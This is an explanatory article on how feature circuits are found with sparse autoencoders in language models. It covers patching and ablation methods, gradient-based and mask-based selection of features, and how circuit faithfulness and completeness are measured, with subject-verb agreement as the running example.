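# Feature circuits found with sparse autoencoders: how many features a concept needs and how faithful the circuit is

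## Sparse autoencoder features and the circuits built from them

A feature circuit is a small set of features inside a language model that together carry one concept or behaviour, such as the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. A separate one-layer network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), extracts these features from the model's internal activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour through its internal parts, look for feature circuits because a person can inspect a few dozen readable features but not millions of raw numbers. They test whether a set of features is a circuit by changing or deleting activations while the model runs.

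### Activations and neurons in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, so the vector is a running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next, according to the model.

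Many neurons, the single coordinates of these vectors and the obvious units to study, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) looked for the residual-stream coordinate that best represents an apostrophe and found that this coordinate stood for different things at different activation strengths.

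The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several features is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible example, a single number that holds two features. The first feature adds 1 when it is present and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value reveals the first and a negative value the second. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand, so rare features can share a dimension with little interference. The paper also describes a cause that involves no overlap. Two features may lie along perpendicular directions that are at an angle to the neuron axes, so that every neuron responds to both. In both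 cases each feature is a direction in the activation space, and an SAE is a method for finding many such directions without anyone naming the concepts beforehand.

### The equation of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes one activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and rewrites it as a weighted sum. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*,

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

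The unit vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and the number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that feature's activation on the current token. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every input. The error term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the SAE does not reconstruct.

To compute the activations, the SAE multiplies $\mathbf{x}$ by a learned matrix, adds a bias and, in the traditional design, sets every negative result to zero. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues, training adjusts the matrices to minimize the squared length of the reconstruction error plus a constant times the sum of the feature activations. The second term pushes most activations to exactly zero. A larger constant gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction, so every SAE trades off sparsity against reconstruction accuracy.

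Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model with 512-dimensional activations. Each dictionary is 64 times as wide, with 32,768 features. On a typical token, about 50 to 110 residual-stream features are active, depending on the layer. The error terms account for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance of the activations.

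### Splicing the autoencoder into the model

An SAE on its own only describes activations. For experiments, researchers splice it into the running model. They run the model up to the point where $\mathbf{x}$ appears, compute the feature activations, take the difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and its reconstruction as the error term, and then put the right-hand side of the equation in the place of $\mathbf{x}$. The two sides are numerically equal, so the later layers receive the same vector as before and the output does not change. But the feature activations are now variables in the model's own computation, and an experimenter can set any of them by hand. Moving feature $j$ from $f_j$ to a new value $f_j'$ replaces the activation by

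$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (f_j' - f_j)\,\mathbf{v}_j,$$

while all other features at that point, and the error term, keep their values. Without the error term the model would run on an approximation, and its output would shift before anyone had touched a feature.

Marks and colleagues treat the whole model, with the SAEs in place, as a graph whose nodes are features and error terms at particular token positions. A feature circuit is a subset of these nodes, sometimes with the edges along which one node influences another. In sentences built from a template, the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes.

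### Subject-verb agreement as the test case

Language models are good at making English verbs agree with their subjects. A model should score "is" above "are" after "The teacher", and "are" above "is" after "The teachers". These two inputs form a contrastive pair, meaning they differ only in the concept under study and call for different outputs. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) generated such pairs from templates in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, switching the subject between singular and plural to make the second input. Marks and colleagues adapted the data into four tasks of different difficulty.

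| Structure | Example input | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

In the third structure, the noun "managers" is closer to the verb than the subject is and has the opposite grammatical number, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce the wrong verb form.

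The choice of paired inputs determines what an experiment can detect. "The teacher" and "The teachers" are both English, both about teaching, and both leave a verb to come. A node that responds to any of these shared properties has much the same activation on both inputs, so exchanging the values has almost no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with world leaders, in which contrasting Angela Merkel with Joe Biden reveals the parts of the model that distinguish the two but misses any part that responds only to the fact that the answer is a country.

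To score the model, researchers usually take the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. For "The teacher" this is

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{is}) - \text{logit}(\text{are}).$$

The logit difference equals the difference of the log-probabilities, because the constant that turns logits into probabilities cancels. (Marks and colleagues write this example with the opposite sign.) *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that the logit difference reflects the success of an intervention better than a count of how often the model's answer flips. An intervention that reduces a strong preference for "is" to a slight one has a large effect, but the count misses it because the answer stays the same.

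### Ablation and the indirect effect

Ablating a node means replacing its activation with a value that lacks the information under study. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the node's average over a dataset. A third method, which many papers call resample ablation, uses the node's activation on another input, typically the other member of the contrastive pair.

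The choice of replacement value can change the result. For example, a feature that detects plural subjects might have activation 4 on "The teachers" and 0 on "The teacher". On the singular input, zero ablation does nothing because the feature is already off. Mean ablation over a balanced dataset sets it to 2, and using its value from the plural input sets it to 4, which may well push the model towards "are".

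In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) prefer mean ablation to zero ablation because later parts of a model may rely on a component's average output as a constant, so setting it to zero disrupts more than the information being studied. They also found zero ablation noisy in practice. However, the mean preserves whatever is constant across the dataset used to compute it. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name occurs twice, and averaging over those sentences would have preserved the repetition, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend values from a contrasting input, which change the chosen concept while controlling for the rest and tend to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces. This requires a second input, so Marks and colleagues set nodes to zero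 where they have only single texts.

The contrastive pair also yields a measure of one node's importance, its indirect effect. Run the model on "The teacher" and record $m$. Run it on "The teachers" and record the value of node $a$. Then run "The teacher" again with $a$ forced to the recorded value, and let everything downstream of it recompute:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

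Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is "The teacher" and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the value that the node takes on "The teachers". With $m$ as defined above, a strongly negative result means that changing this node alone shifts the model's preference some way from "is" towards "are". The term comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics used to study which intermediate variables a cause acts through. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a patient who gives up tobacco, and ask how much of the change in health depends on whether the nicotine came from smoke, patches or gum. In a language model, the cause is the swapped subject, the outcome is the preference between verb forms, and the candidate mediators are the nodes. Methods for choosing a circuit score the nodes by this effect or an approximation to it, and keep those with large scores.

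### What it takes for features to mediate a concept

A set of features mediates a concept if the concept influences the output through them. Keeping only those features should then preserve the behaviour, and removing them should destroy it. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate its complement, which is everything in the model outside the circuit, and check whether the model still produces the right verb. Faithfulness is the share of performance that survives this ablation. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they ablate the circuit and keep the complement intact.

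Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy network in which a component C depends on components A and B. If C needs both, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not repair it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone repairs the behaviour, but corrupting A alone does no harm because B is enough. Real models contain both arrangements. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that copy a name to the output only after an experimenter disables the heads that normally do so. Such backups usually compensate only in part, so an ablation can still reveal the main component. McGrath and colleagues, whom Heimersheim and Nanda cite, measured the compensation at about 70 per cent.

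*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same mismatch mathematically. The effect of inserting a component's activation from another input depends on how much that activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of deleting the component depends only on its activation on the current input. In general, these two quantities are unrelated. For example, deleting the plural detector above changes nothing on "The teacher", but inserting its activation from "The teachers" may have a large effect.

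A feature that activates when a concept is present may not mediate the behavior being studied. For example, a feature that activates on every plural noun might help the model choose a later pronoun but play no part in choosing the verb. Researchers usually label features in bulk by having a language model describe the texts on which a feature activates, then checking how well the description predicts its activation on other texts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that a description that passes this check separates activating from non-activating contexts but does not confirm that the feature has a causal role. Cunningham and colleagues examined a feature's input and its effect separately. They found that one feature activates almost only on apostrophes, and that removing it from the residual stream most reduced the logit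 of "s", the letter that follows an apostrophe in possessives and in words like "let's".

An ablation supports a claim only about that ablation on the tested prompts, and Joshi and colleagues point out that it does not show that the behaviour is located only in this circuit. Inserting a value can also change the output through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use for the task. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a case in which the intervention activated a normally dormant pathway in this way.

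### From circuits of attention heads to circuits of features

Olah and colleagues defined circuits over features, understood as meaningful directions, in 2020, before SAEs were used on language models. Researchers had no general way to find such directions in language models, so they studied the components built into the architecture. Finlayson and colleagues measured indirect effects for single neurons. Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit has 26 attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block, and they tested it by mean-ablating the other heads. However, heads are coarse units, and the same head may have a different function on other texts.

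Cunningham and colleagues swapped the values of individual SAE features at one layer of Pythia-410M, using the same kind of sentence. They needed fewer swaps to change the output by a given amount than with principal components, a standard way of splitting vectors into directions. They also traced a feature that predicts closing parentheses back to the earlier features that activate it, and Marks and colleagues credit this work as an inspiration.

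*Sparse Feature Circuits*, first posted in March 2024 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, extended the search to every layer at once. In its circuit for simple subject-verb agreement, features in early layers detect the number of the subject and feed features in later layers that promote the matching verb form. When a relative clause intervenes, the circuit gains features that detect the start of the clause, and attention carries the number information to the clause's last token. Someone looking only at what activates these clause detectors would not have classed them as grammatical number features.

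Marks and colleagues also asked people to rate the interpretability of neurons and SAE features from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33, random SAE features 53, and the top features for agreement across a relative clause 62. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, and a random sample of people would probably have given more varied ratings.

More recent work has weakened the case against building circuits from neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, before its final matrix mixes them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of roughly a hundred of these neurons was enough to control subject-verb agreement. Because these neurons are the model's own coordinates,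 a circuit built from them has no error term.

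## How the features of a circuit are selected

Measuring the indirect effect of every node exactly requires an extra model run for each node and each pair of inputs. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M provide about 590,000 candidate features at every token position. A feature that is inactive on both inputs has no effect and needs no run, but about 1,900 features are active on a typical token. With 300 pairs of six-token sentences, exact scores would still take more than three million runs. Most methods therefore use gradients to estimate the effects of all nodes at once and keep the nodes with the largest estimates. Learned masks and sparse regression instead choose the features jointly.

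### Attribution patching

The gradient of $m$ with respect to a node is the change in $m$ per unit of change in that node's activation, for very small changes. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the actual change between the two inputs:

$$\hat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes record the activations on the two inputs, and one backward pass computes the gradient for every node. Suppose a plural detector has activation 0 on "The teacher" and 4 on "The teachers", and the gradient of $m$ on "The teacher" is −0.5. The estimate is then −0.5 × 4 = −2, so inserting the plural value should lower the preference for "is" by two logits. An error term is a vector, so its estimate is the dot product of the gradient and the difference between its values on the two inputs, which is also a single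 number.

With SAEs inserted into the model, a naive gradient computation returns 0 for every feature. The error term is the activation minus its reconstruction, so when a feature changes the reconstruction, the error term changes by the opposite amount and their sum stays the same. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the error term as a constant when computing gradients. That alone would distort the gradients that reach earlier layers, so they also copy the gradient at the SAE's output to its input.

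The method estimates effects by extrapolating linearly from the clean activation, so it is inaccurate where the model's response is nonlinear. Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences containing an intervening relative clause. The estimates were mostly good, but they were too small for nodes in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream.

Attention can cause such errors. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn raw scores into shares of attention over token positions, which add up to 1. When one position has nearly the whole share, the softmax is saturated, and a small change in the scores barely alters the shares, although a large change could move the attention elsewhere. *AtP* (2024) reports many nodes with large true effects but low estimated ranks, especially among queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its scores.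 The proposed correction recomputes the shares with the inserted query or key and multiplies the change in the shares by the gradient with respect to them, so the linear approximation begins only after the softmax. Residual-stream features influence where a head attends through the same queries and keys, so saturation can hide their effects too.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a repair that takes less compute. The method scores all attention heads with attribution patching, computes a reliability score for each estimate, and corrects only the unreliable estimates with a second-order term that accounts for the curvature of $m$.

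### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two activations:

$$\hat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m\Big|_{a_{\text{patch}} + \frac{k}{N}(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{patch}})}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$. Suppose $m$ is constant while the plural detector's activation is below 1, and falls by one logit for each unit above that. Raising the activation from 0 to 4 then has a true effect of −3. Attribution patching gives 0, because the gradient at 0 is 0. Of the ten points 4, 3.6, 3.2, ..., 0.4, eight are above 1, where the gradient is −1, so the average gradient is −0.8 and the estimate is 4 × −0.8 = −3.2. With more points, the estimate for a single feature would approach the exact effect.

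The amount of extra computation depends on the model's depth as well as on $N$. Changing an early feature also changes later ones, so features at different depths need separate runs. Features of the same SAE do not depend on each other, so they can all be changed in the same run. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients in their experiments because it was more accurate for the early layers, and they accepted the extra computation because Pythia-70M is small.

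*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a variant called EAP-IG on models with up to four billion parameters. EAP-IG moves along a straight line between the two inputs themselves, so every node in the model changes together and the same passes score all of them.

### Relevance patching (RelP)

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho$:

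$$\hat{\text{IE}}_{\text{RelP}}(a) = \rho_a\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's prediction. That method divides the output among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and so on back through the network, with rules designed to keep the total the same at every layer. Arora and colleagues, who developed the same method concurrently, describe it as taking ordinary gradients in a replacement model that has the same forward pass as the original but treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants in the backward pass.

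| Operation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Divides a vector by a measure of its size | The divisor is a constant |
| Attention | Mixes token positions according to the attention shares | The shares are constants |
| Activation function, such as SiLU | Multiplies $x$ by a factor that depends on $x$ | The factor is a constant |
| Gate | Multiplies two activations | Each gradient is half its usual size |

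The last rule prevents double counting. If a gate multiplies 2 by 3, the product is 6, but each input's value times its gradient is also 6, so the two contributions total 12. Halving each contribution gives 3 and 3, which add up to the product.

Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods' estimates with exact effects on 100 prompts of the kind that GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The comparison covered whole attention blocks, MLPs and residual-stream vectors, so the results do not establish the same gain for SAE features. In Pythia-70M, the SAE circuits that RelP found were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, and finding them took less computation. In Llama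 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that RelP slightly improved on integrated gradients for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not for residual-stream SAEs.

Treating the attention shares as constants gives a score of 0 to any feature that affects the output only by changing where a head attends, however large its true effect. *AtP* recomputes the shares to capture such effects, which RelP leaves out.

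### From scores to a set of nodes

To find which nodes matter for the task, Marks and colleagues average each node's effect over many examples. For sentences from a template, they average over all the sentence pairs, separately for each token position. In ordinary text, a token's position has no fixed role, so they sum a feature's effects over all positions in a text and then average over texts. The feature then appears in the circuit as a single node that covers every position.

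They keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value, so the circuit also includes nodes that push the model towards the wrong verb. In their published diagrams, the threshold is 0.1 for agreement across a relative clause or prepositional phrase and 0.2 for the other two structures. Arora and colleagues instead rank the nodes and take the top $k$, which lets them compare neurons with SAE features at the same circuit size.

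A node that matters on only a few sentences can have a small average effect. For example, a feature with an effect of 1 on one sentence in twenty, and no effect on the others, has an average effect of 0.05 and falls below a threshold of 0.1. Positive and negative effects on different sentences can also cancel out.

Li and Subramani build a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples from the nodes with the top $K$ per cent of scores, with $K$ between 1 and 30. They then keep the nodes that recur. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$ and $n$ is the number of examples, the consensus circuit is

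$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P \right\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if node $c$ belongs to that example's circuit and 0 otherwise. At $P = 50\%$, a node must appear in at least half of the circuits, and at $P = 100\%$ in all of them. Once a node is in an example's circuit, the size of its effect makes no further difference. A node that barely reaches the top 10 per cent on every example stays, while one with a very large effect on 40 per cent of examples and none on the rest is dropped at $P = 50\%$.

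The same percentage also gives very different numbers of nodes, depending on their kind. In the models that Li and Subramani studied, the top 10 per cent is between 23 and 119 attention heads and MLP blocks, or between roughly 23,000 and 35,000 neurons. Taking the consensus over examples can reduce these numbers considerably.

### Two features that can each do the work alone

Even exact indirect effects can be a poor guide to which features belong together. Suppose the output depends on two features through

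$$y = \min(1,\, a + b),$$

with $a = b = 1$ on the clean input, and ablation sets a feature to 0. Ablating $a$ leaves $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and ablating $b$ does the same. Each feature has an indirect effect of exactly 0, so any positive threshold drops both. But ablating both reduces the output from 1 to 0, which means that the remaining circuit does no better than the fully ablated model.

Attribution patching fails in the same way. The sum $a + b$ is 2, well inside the flat part of the function, so the gradient is 0. The curvature is also 0 there, so a second-order correction at this point would add nothing.

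Integrated gradients can find both features if they move together. If both are set to $t$ and $t$ rises from 0 to 1, the output is $2t$ until $t$ reaches one half, and 1 after that. The gradient with respect to each feature is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so each feature gets a score of 0.5 in absolute value. The two scores add up to 1, which is the drop in output from ablating both, and a threshold below 0.5 keeps both. If one feature moves while the other stays at 1, the output doesn't change and both scores are 0 again. Treating the function as a constant factor, as RelP does with activation functions, also gives each feature 0.5, because the output is half of $a + b$ when both features are 1.

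Here, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy network, restoring a feature gives a different result from ablating it. When $a = b = 0$, restoring either feature raises the output from 0 to 1, so each has an effect of 1.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research programme, criticizes threshold methods for scoring nodes independently and suggests that these methods may leave some features "orphaned", with no route to the output. For example, an early feature with an effect of 1 might act through twenty later features with effects of 0.05 each. A threshold of 0.1 keeps the early feature but drops all twenty later ones, so the early feature can no longer influence the output through them. The researchers demonstrated a similar failure in a toy model but had not yet checked whether it explains their results on real circuits.

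Removing nodes one at a time and measuring the effects again after each removal avoids the problem in the $\min$ example. Once $a$ is gone, ablating $b$ lowers the output by 1, so $b$ stays. ACDC, an earlier algorithm for finding circuits, prunes a model this way, but the Gemma researchers considered it too computationally demanding. As a possible compromise, they suggested running integrated gradients repeatedly and removing only the features with the smallest effects each time.

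### Learned masks

A mask gives every node a switch, with 1 for keeping the node and 0 for ablating it. The aim is to preserve the behaviour with as few switches on as possible. There are too many combinations to try them all, and gradient descent cannot adjust a switch that has only two positions. Continuous sparsification, a technique from model pruning, replaces each switch with a smooth function of a trainable number $s_i$:

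$$z_i = \sigma(\beta s_i), \qquad \min_{s}\; L(z) + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss $L$ measures how badly the masked model performs, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each additional node. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), which applies this technique to a model's weights, $\beta$ increases after each pass through the training data. This makes the sigmoid steeper, and most switches end up close to 0 or 1. A final step sets each switch to exactly 0 or 1 according to the sign of $s_i$. The model stays frozen throughout.

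*Circuit Compositions* (2024) applies the technique to activations instead of weights, which brings it closer to the ablation experiments that define a circuit. A switch set to 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a switch set to 0 replaces it with the ablation value. During training, values between 0 and 1 mix the two.

The Gemma project learns such masks for SAE features in Gemma 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. It uses four residual-stream SAEs spaced about ten layers apart, with a separate mask for each token position in the template. Switching a feature off replaces its activation with its average at that position. The loss compares the circuit's logit difference with the full model's, and a sparsity multiplier serves as $\lambda$. Matching the full model matters because a mask that only maximized the logit difference could switch off features that favour the wrong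 answer, and the circuit would then outperform the model it should explain.

In the $\min$ example, suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the masked output and 1. Adding a penalty of $\lambda$ for each kept feature gives a total of $2\lambda$ for keeping both features, $\lambda$ for keeping one, and 1 for keeping neither. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the best mask keeps exactly one feature. Either feature is sufficient, so the choice between them is arbitrary and may depend on the starting values. Removing the selected feature from the full model would not change the output, because the other feature is enough to produce it. A small mask can therefore omit features that the model uses. *Circuit Compositions* likewise optimizes for faithfulness and small size but leaves completeness out of its loss.

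A reader of the Gemma report compared the method to lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients. Lasso often picks one representative from a group of closely related variables, and it can miss variables that matter only in combination. Mask training also evaluates only the masked model's performance, so the selected features might produce the right answer in that model without being the ones the intact model relies on. The Gemma researchers ran separate ablations to check for this.

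Masks gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients at the same number of features on all the tasks tested. Ten training runs with different sparsity multipliers produced largely nested circuits, in which nearly all the features of a smaller circuit also belonged to the larger ones. This is some evidence that the choice of features is not arbitrary, though varying the multiplier is a weaker test than using new training data.

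Another reader pointed out that an earlier comparison had found no such advantage for subnetwork probing, a similar masking technique. The researchers replied that the earlier work measured overlap with circuits found by hand, whereas theirs measured faithfulness and completeness. The earlier work also used attention heads and MLPs instead of SAE features. The researchers had not tried masks on neurons, so their results could not show whether SAE features explained the difference.

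*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains a mask to select nodes, which are individual coordinates of a model's activations. The training loss combines the error on the task with the number of nodes kept. At every level of task performance tested, the resulting circuits were much smaller than those found by ranking nodes by gradient attribution. But the first rounds of training gave poor results, which improved only after an extensive search over training settings. Each training step also requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so learning a good mask can take far more compute than calculating a set of attribution scores.

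### Sparse regression on recorded activations

CircuitLasso, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduced in June 2026, uses neither interventions nor gradients through the language model. It runs the model once on each of $M$ inputs and records the feature activations. For an earlier location $i$ and a later location $j$, it then solves

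$$\hat{A}_{i,j} = \arg\min_{A}\; \|Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1.$$

The matrices $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the recorded activations, with one row per feature and one column per input. The first term is the squared error in predicting the later features from the earlier ones. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly 0. Each nonzero weight becomes an edge between two features. A separate regression predicts the answer to a task from the features at one location, and the features with nonzero weights are the most useful for that prediction.

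With $D$ features per location, the computation needed to connect two locations grows with $MD^2/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is how close the solution must come to the optimum. Predicting the task's answer takes only $MD/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For dictionaries of 32,768 features, a single pair of locations has more than a billion possible weights. However, the regression is convex, so unlike mask training it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

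Yin and colleagues also calculated when CircuitLasso needs less compute than EAP-IG to find circuits of neurons. CircuitLasso's compute grows roughly with the square of the number of locations, so it is guaranteed to need less when the texts are long enough and the locations few enough. The calculation counts one backward pass per input for EAP-IG, but averaging gradients over several points requires more, so the actual difference could be larger.

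Because the method avoids interventions, its weights describe only statistical relationships. If an unrecorded feature drives two recorded ones, the regression may connect them although neither affects the other. Attention and the other nonlinear steps in a transformer also violate the assumption that each feature is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Yin and colleagues present the result as a map of the strongest dependencies, not as a measurement of causal effects. In the $\min$ example, if $a$ and $b$ are equal on every recorded input, the regression can give all the weight to either one or divide it between them, with the same error and the same penalty.

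CircuitLasso does not optimize for faithfulness. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that learned masks have an advantage here, and leave an experimental comparison to future work. CircuitLasso recovered known circuits about as accurately as gradient-based methods, but researchers still need to run an ablation test before using a map of dependencies between features to support a claim about behaviour.

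### Edges between the selected features

For an earlier node $u$ and a later node $d$, Marks and colleagues estimate the effect that $u$ has on $m$ through $d$ by multiplying two gradients and the change in $u$:

$$\hat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m\;\nabla_u d\;(u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

If an upstream feature $u$ rises by 4, each unit of $u$ raises a downstream feature $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ lowers the metric $m$ by 0.3, the edge from $u$ to $d$ has an effect of −0.6 on $m$. Some of the influence between residual-stream features in adjacent layers passes through the attention block or MLP between them. Marks and colleagues subtract this part to avoid counting effects that other edges already explain. They then apply a second threshold to the edges, which was a tenth of the node threshold in all four agreement circuits.

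Arora and colleagues computed edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons with RelP. They blocked gradients through the MLPs between two neurons to isolate the direct effect, and removed any neuron left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. These direct edges produced more faithful circuits than edges that included indirect routes.

The masks in the Gemma project select only nodes. The arrows in the project's diagrams show the direction in which attention can move information, not measured connections between features. A mask over edges is possible, but it needs a switch for every candidate pair of features, and Yin and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size.

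### The inputs and autoencoders required

Paired inputs let a researcher specify the concept precisely, but many behaviours have no obvious contrasting input. Without one, attribution patching, integrated gradients and RelP can use 0 as the patch value. Marks and colleagues did this for a profession classifier and for thousands of behaviours they found by clustering ordinary text. A single text may have no wrong answer to subtract, so they measured the negative log-probability of the correct answer. CircuitLasso needs only a collection of inputs, plus the answers if the circuit should include the prediction.

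When examples follow a template, the subject always occupies the same position, so researchers can average each feature's activation at that position and learn a mask for it alone. The Gemma researchers used such averages to keep features shared by all the examples out of the circuit. In a task about Python code, a feature that detects Python is active on every example, so replacing it with its average changes little and the circuit can omit it. Zero ablation would remove the feature, so the circuit would have to include it and everything else the examples share. Without a template, the researchers expected to need zero ablation and a single mask for all token positions.

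The number of SAEs is a larger obstacle for big models. Placing one on every attention output, MLP output and residual stream of an 80-layer model such as Llama 70B would require 240 SAEs. The Gemma project uses only four, on the grounds that the residual stream at any layer contains everything that later layers receive. Its circuits therefore show which information passes through those four layers, but not where the model computes it. A name that appears early in the prompt and is used only at the end needs a feature at each of the four SAEs, even if nothing happens to it in between. One reader noted that, by the same argument, a single SAE at the last layer could recover the model's behaviour while revealing almost nothing about how the model produces it.

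## How circuit size and retained performance are measured

Papers on feature circuits usually report the circuit's size and the share of the model's performance that it retains. Both numbers depend on conventions that differ between papers, so the same circuit can receive very different scores.

### The faithfulness formula

Let $m(C)$ be the average of some performance measure, such as the logit difference, when the model runs with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated. Let $M$ be the full model and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit, meaning the model with every node ablated. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as

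$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. The formula subtracts $m(\emptyset)$ because a fully ablated model can still perform well above zero. For example, it can choose correctly between two verb forms half the time by chance.

Suppose the full model has an accuracy of 95 per cent, the fully ablated model 50 per cent and the circuit 86 per cent. The raw ratio is 86/95, or 91 per cent, but faithfulness is

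$$\frac{86 - 50}{95 - 50} = \frac{36}{45} = 80\%.$$

A circuit performing at chance would have a raw ratio of 53 per cent and a faithfulness of 0. With logit differences of 4.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the ablated model and 3.0 for the circuit, faithfulness is (3.0 − 0.2)/(4.0 − 0.2), or 74 per cent. The raw ratio is 75 per cent, and the correction is small because the ablated model gives the verbs almost equal logits.

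Completeness uses the same formula for the complement, $M \setminus C$:

$$F(M \setminus C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

If accuracy falls to 59 per cent when researchers ablate only the circuit, this score is 9/45, or 20 per cent. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and the ideal is 0. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) instead reports the share of performance lost, which is 1 minus this score, or 80 per cent in this example.

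Faithfulness and completeness do not have to add up to 1. In the earlier example $y = \min(1, a + b)$, a circuit that contains only $a$ has a faithfulness of 1, and so does its complement.

### Accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence

Accuracy can stay perfect while the logit difference shrinks. Suppose the right verb's logit is 4 higher than the wrong verb's in the full model on every sentence, and 1 higher in the circuit. Both are right every time, so faithfulness measured by accuracy is 1. With a baseline logit difference of 0.2, faithfulness measured by logit difference is 0.8/3.8, or 21 per cent. The full model gives the right verb about 55 times the probability of the wrong one, and the circuit gives it less than 3 times.

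An average logit difference can also hide errors. Suppose a circuit gives the right verb a logit 9 higher than the wrong verb on half the sentences and 1 lower on the other half. Its average difference is 4. If the full model's average is also 4, the circuit matches it but has an accuracy of only 50 per cent.

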